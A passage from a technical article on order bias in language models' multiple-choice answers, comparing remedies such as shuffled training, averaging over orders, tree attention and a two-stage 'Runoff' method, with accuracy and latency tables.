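Shuffled training appears to help little compared with the baseline, but more compared with a model trained for the same number of rounds without shuffling. After four rounds, the model trained in one fixed order lost 16.8 points in the worst order, while the one trained with shuffling lost 12.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeating the data caused overfitting, which cancelled most of the benefit of shuffling.

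Averaging more orders kept reducing the loss but did not eliminate it. Eight random orders did slightly better than all rotations, even though the rotations took more passes (ten on MMLU-Pro and 60 on MASSIVE). This may be due to the imbalance within pairs of options that Yuan and Yuan pointed out in rotations.

Tree attention removed the order effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Over all seven tests, the trained version and the baseline both averaged 67.9%, while separate encoding averaged 60.5%. Switching the baseline's mask and position numbers without retraining reduced its average by 1.1 points. This model seems to have lost little when its options could no longer interact, as long as each option could use information from the question and the read-out token could compare the options.

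Each training step took about 20% longer with tree attention, and the median time to answer a question about a long document rose from 413 ms to 598 ms. The comparison covers only one family of small models, although a 4-billion-parameter version with the same design reached 74.3% over the seven tests. None of these models writes out its reasoning, so the results don't show how tree attention would affect a model that does.

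### Remedies that need no access to the model

Tree attention requires control over the mask and the position numbers, so only developers and people who run open models can use it. Shuffled training requires a model that the user can fine-tune. PriDe requires a probability for every option, which decision models such as Jev return. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not return these probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by drawing 100 answers to each prompt.

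A user of a closed model can still shuffle the options or average over orders. *Consider, Then Choose* describes another method, called Runoff, that makes the answer independent of the order and works through an ordinary service. It has two stages:

1. The model judges each option alone, as a yes/no question. The log-odds of "yes" become the option's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Runoff keeps the leading options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, and at least three of them.
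2. It ranks these options by score, presents the model with every rotation of that ranking, and averages the log-probabilities.

The first stage never shows the model a list, and the second builds its lists from the scores. The original order therefore doesn't enter either stage. The table gives average accuracy over five tests, and the share of questions whose answer changed after one shuffle:

| Model | Accuracy, one list | Changed | Accuracy, all rotations | Changed | Accuracy, Runoff | Changed |
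|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% | 5.3% | 81.5% | 2.2% | 81.5% | 0.9% |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7% | 9.8% | 78.4% | 5.4% | 78.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% | 13.2% | 77.2% | 6.6% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 7.1% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 22.8% | 66.8% | 11.6% | 65.8% | 0% |

Jev and Mercury Decide still changed some answers because they don't always return the same probabilities for the same yes/no question, which can alter the shortlist.

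The second-stage comparison raised the average accuracy of the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, from 63.3% when each option was scored alone to 69.0%. Runoff is weakest on questions that need reasoning, because the correct option may score poorly on its own and miss the shortlist. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with all rotations.

How much computation Runoff needs depends on how clearly the model separates the options in the first stage. With 20 banking categories, Qwen3-8B took 77 ms per question with Runoff and 308 ms with all rotations, because the shortlist usually had only a few options. But when Liu and colleagues applied Runoff to their smaller baseline with 151 options, it needed an average of 98 passes per question, so roughly 97 options must have made the shortlist.

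Shortlists also helped little in *Rigel-Ladon*, another study of Laya. The study built the shortlists from Laya's answer to the full list, so the original order could still affect which options were shortlisted. The best shortlist size raised accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and none of the gains was statistically clear.

Sorting the options alphabetically before sending them takes much less computation. The same set of options then always produces the same prompt, so a model that answers identical prompts identically will make the same choice. But the model's position bias remains, and the option that comes first in the alphabet always gets the advantage. If the options are job applicants, this is unfair to those whose names come late in the alphabet. Averaging over all rotations of the sorted list also makes the result independent of the original order, and it puts each option in every position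 once.

*Consider, Then Choose* tested Runoff on the two open models using a single list of options, ranked by each model's own scores. Changing the original order didn't change any answers, but average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% when Runoff used all rotations of that list.

### The same wrong answer in every order

An order-invariant model can still be wrong. *Rigel-Ladon* tested three versions of Laya on its 270 questions, each with twelve options in 24 random orders. The parallel layout is a form of tree attention.

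| Version of Laya | Right in every order | Right in some orders | Wrong in every order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54% | 31.5% | 14% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 86% | 10.7% | 3% | 92.7% |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 92% | 0% | 8% | 92.2% |

The share of questions the model got right in every order was 6 percentage points higher with the parallel layout than with shuffled training, and the share it got wrong in every order was 5 points higher. Average accuracy hardly changed. Errors under the parallel layout are harder to find, because asking again in another order no longer exposes them.

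Order invariance doesn't remove other biases either. In *Maya a1*, the version with the parallel layout still favoured some option names over others when the descriptions were identical, about as strongly as the version with shuffled training. A company that used this model to choose between two tools could get an answer that stayed the same in either order but depended on the tools' names.

A better model can be the safer choice even if the order of options affects it. In Liu and colleagues' seven tests, the 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention answered 74.3% of questions correctly, whatever the order. Mammoth, which is almost seven times as large and has no protection against order effects, gave the right answer in every order tested for 82.2% of the questions.
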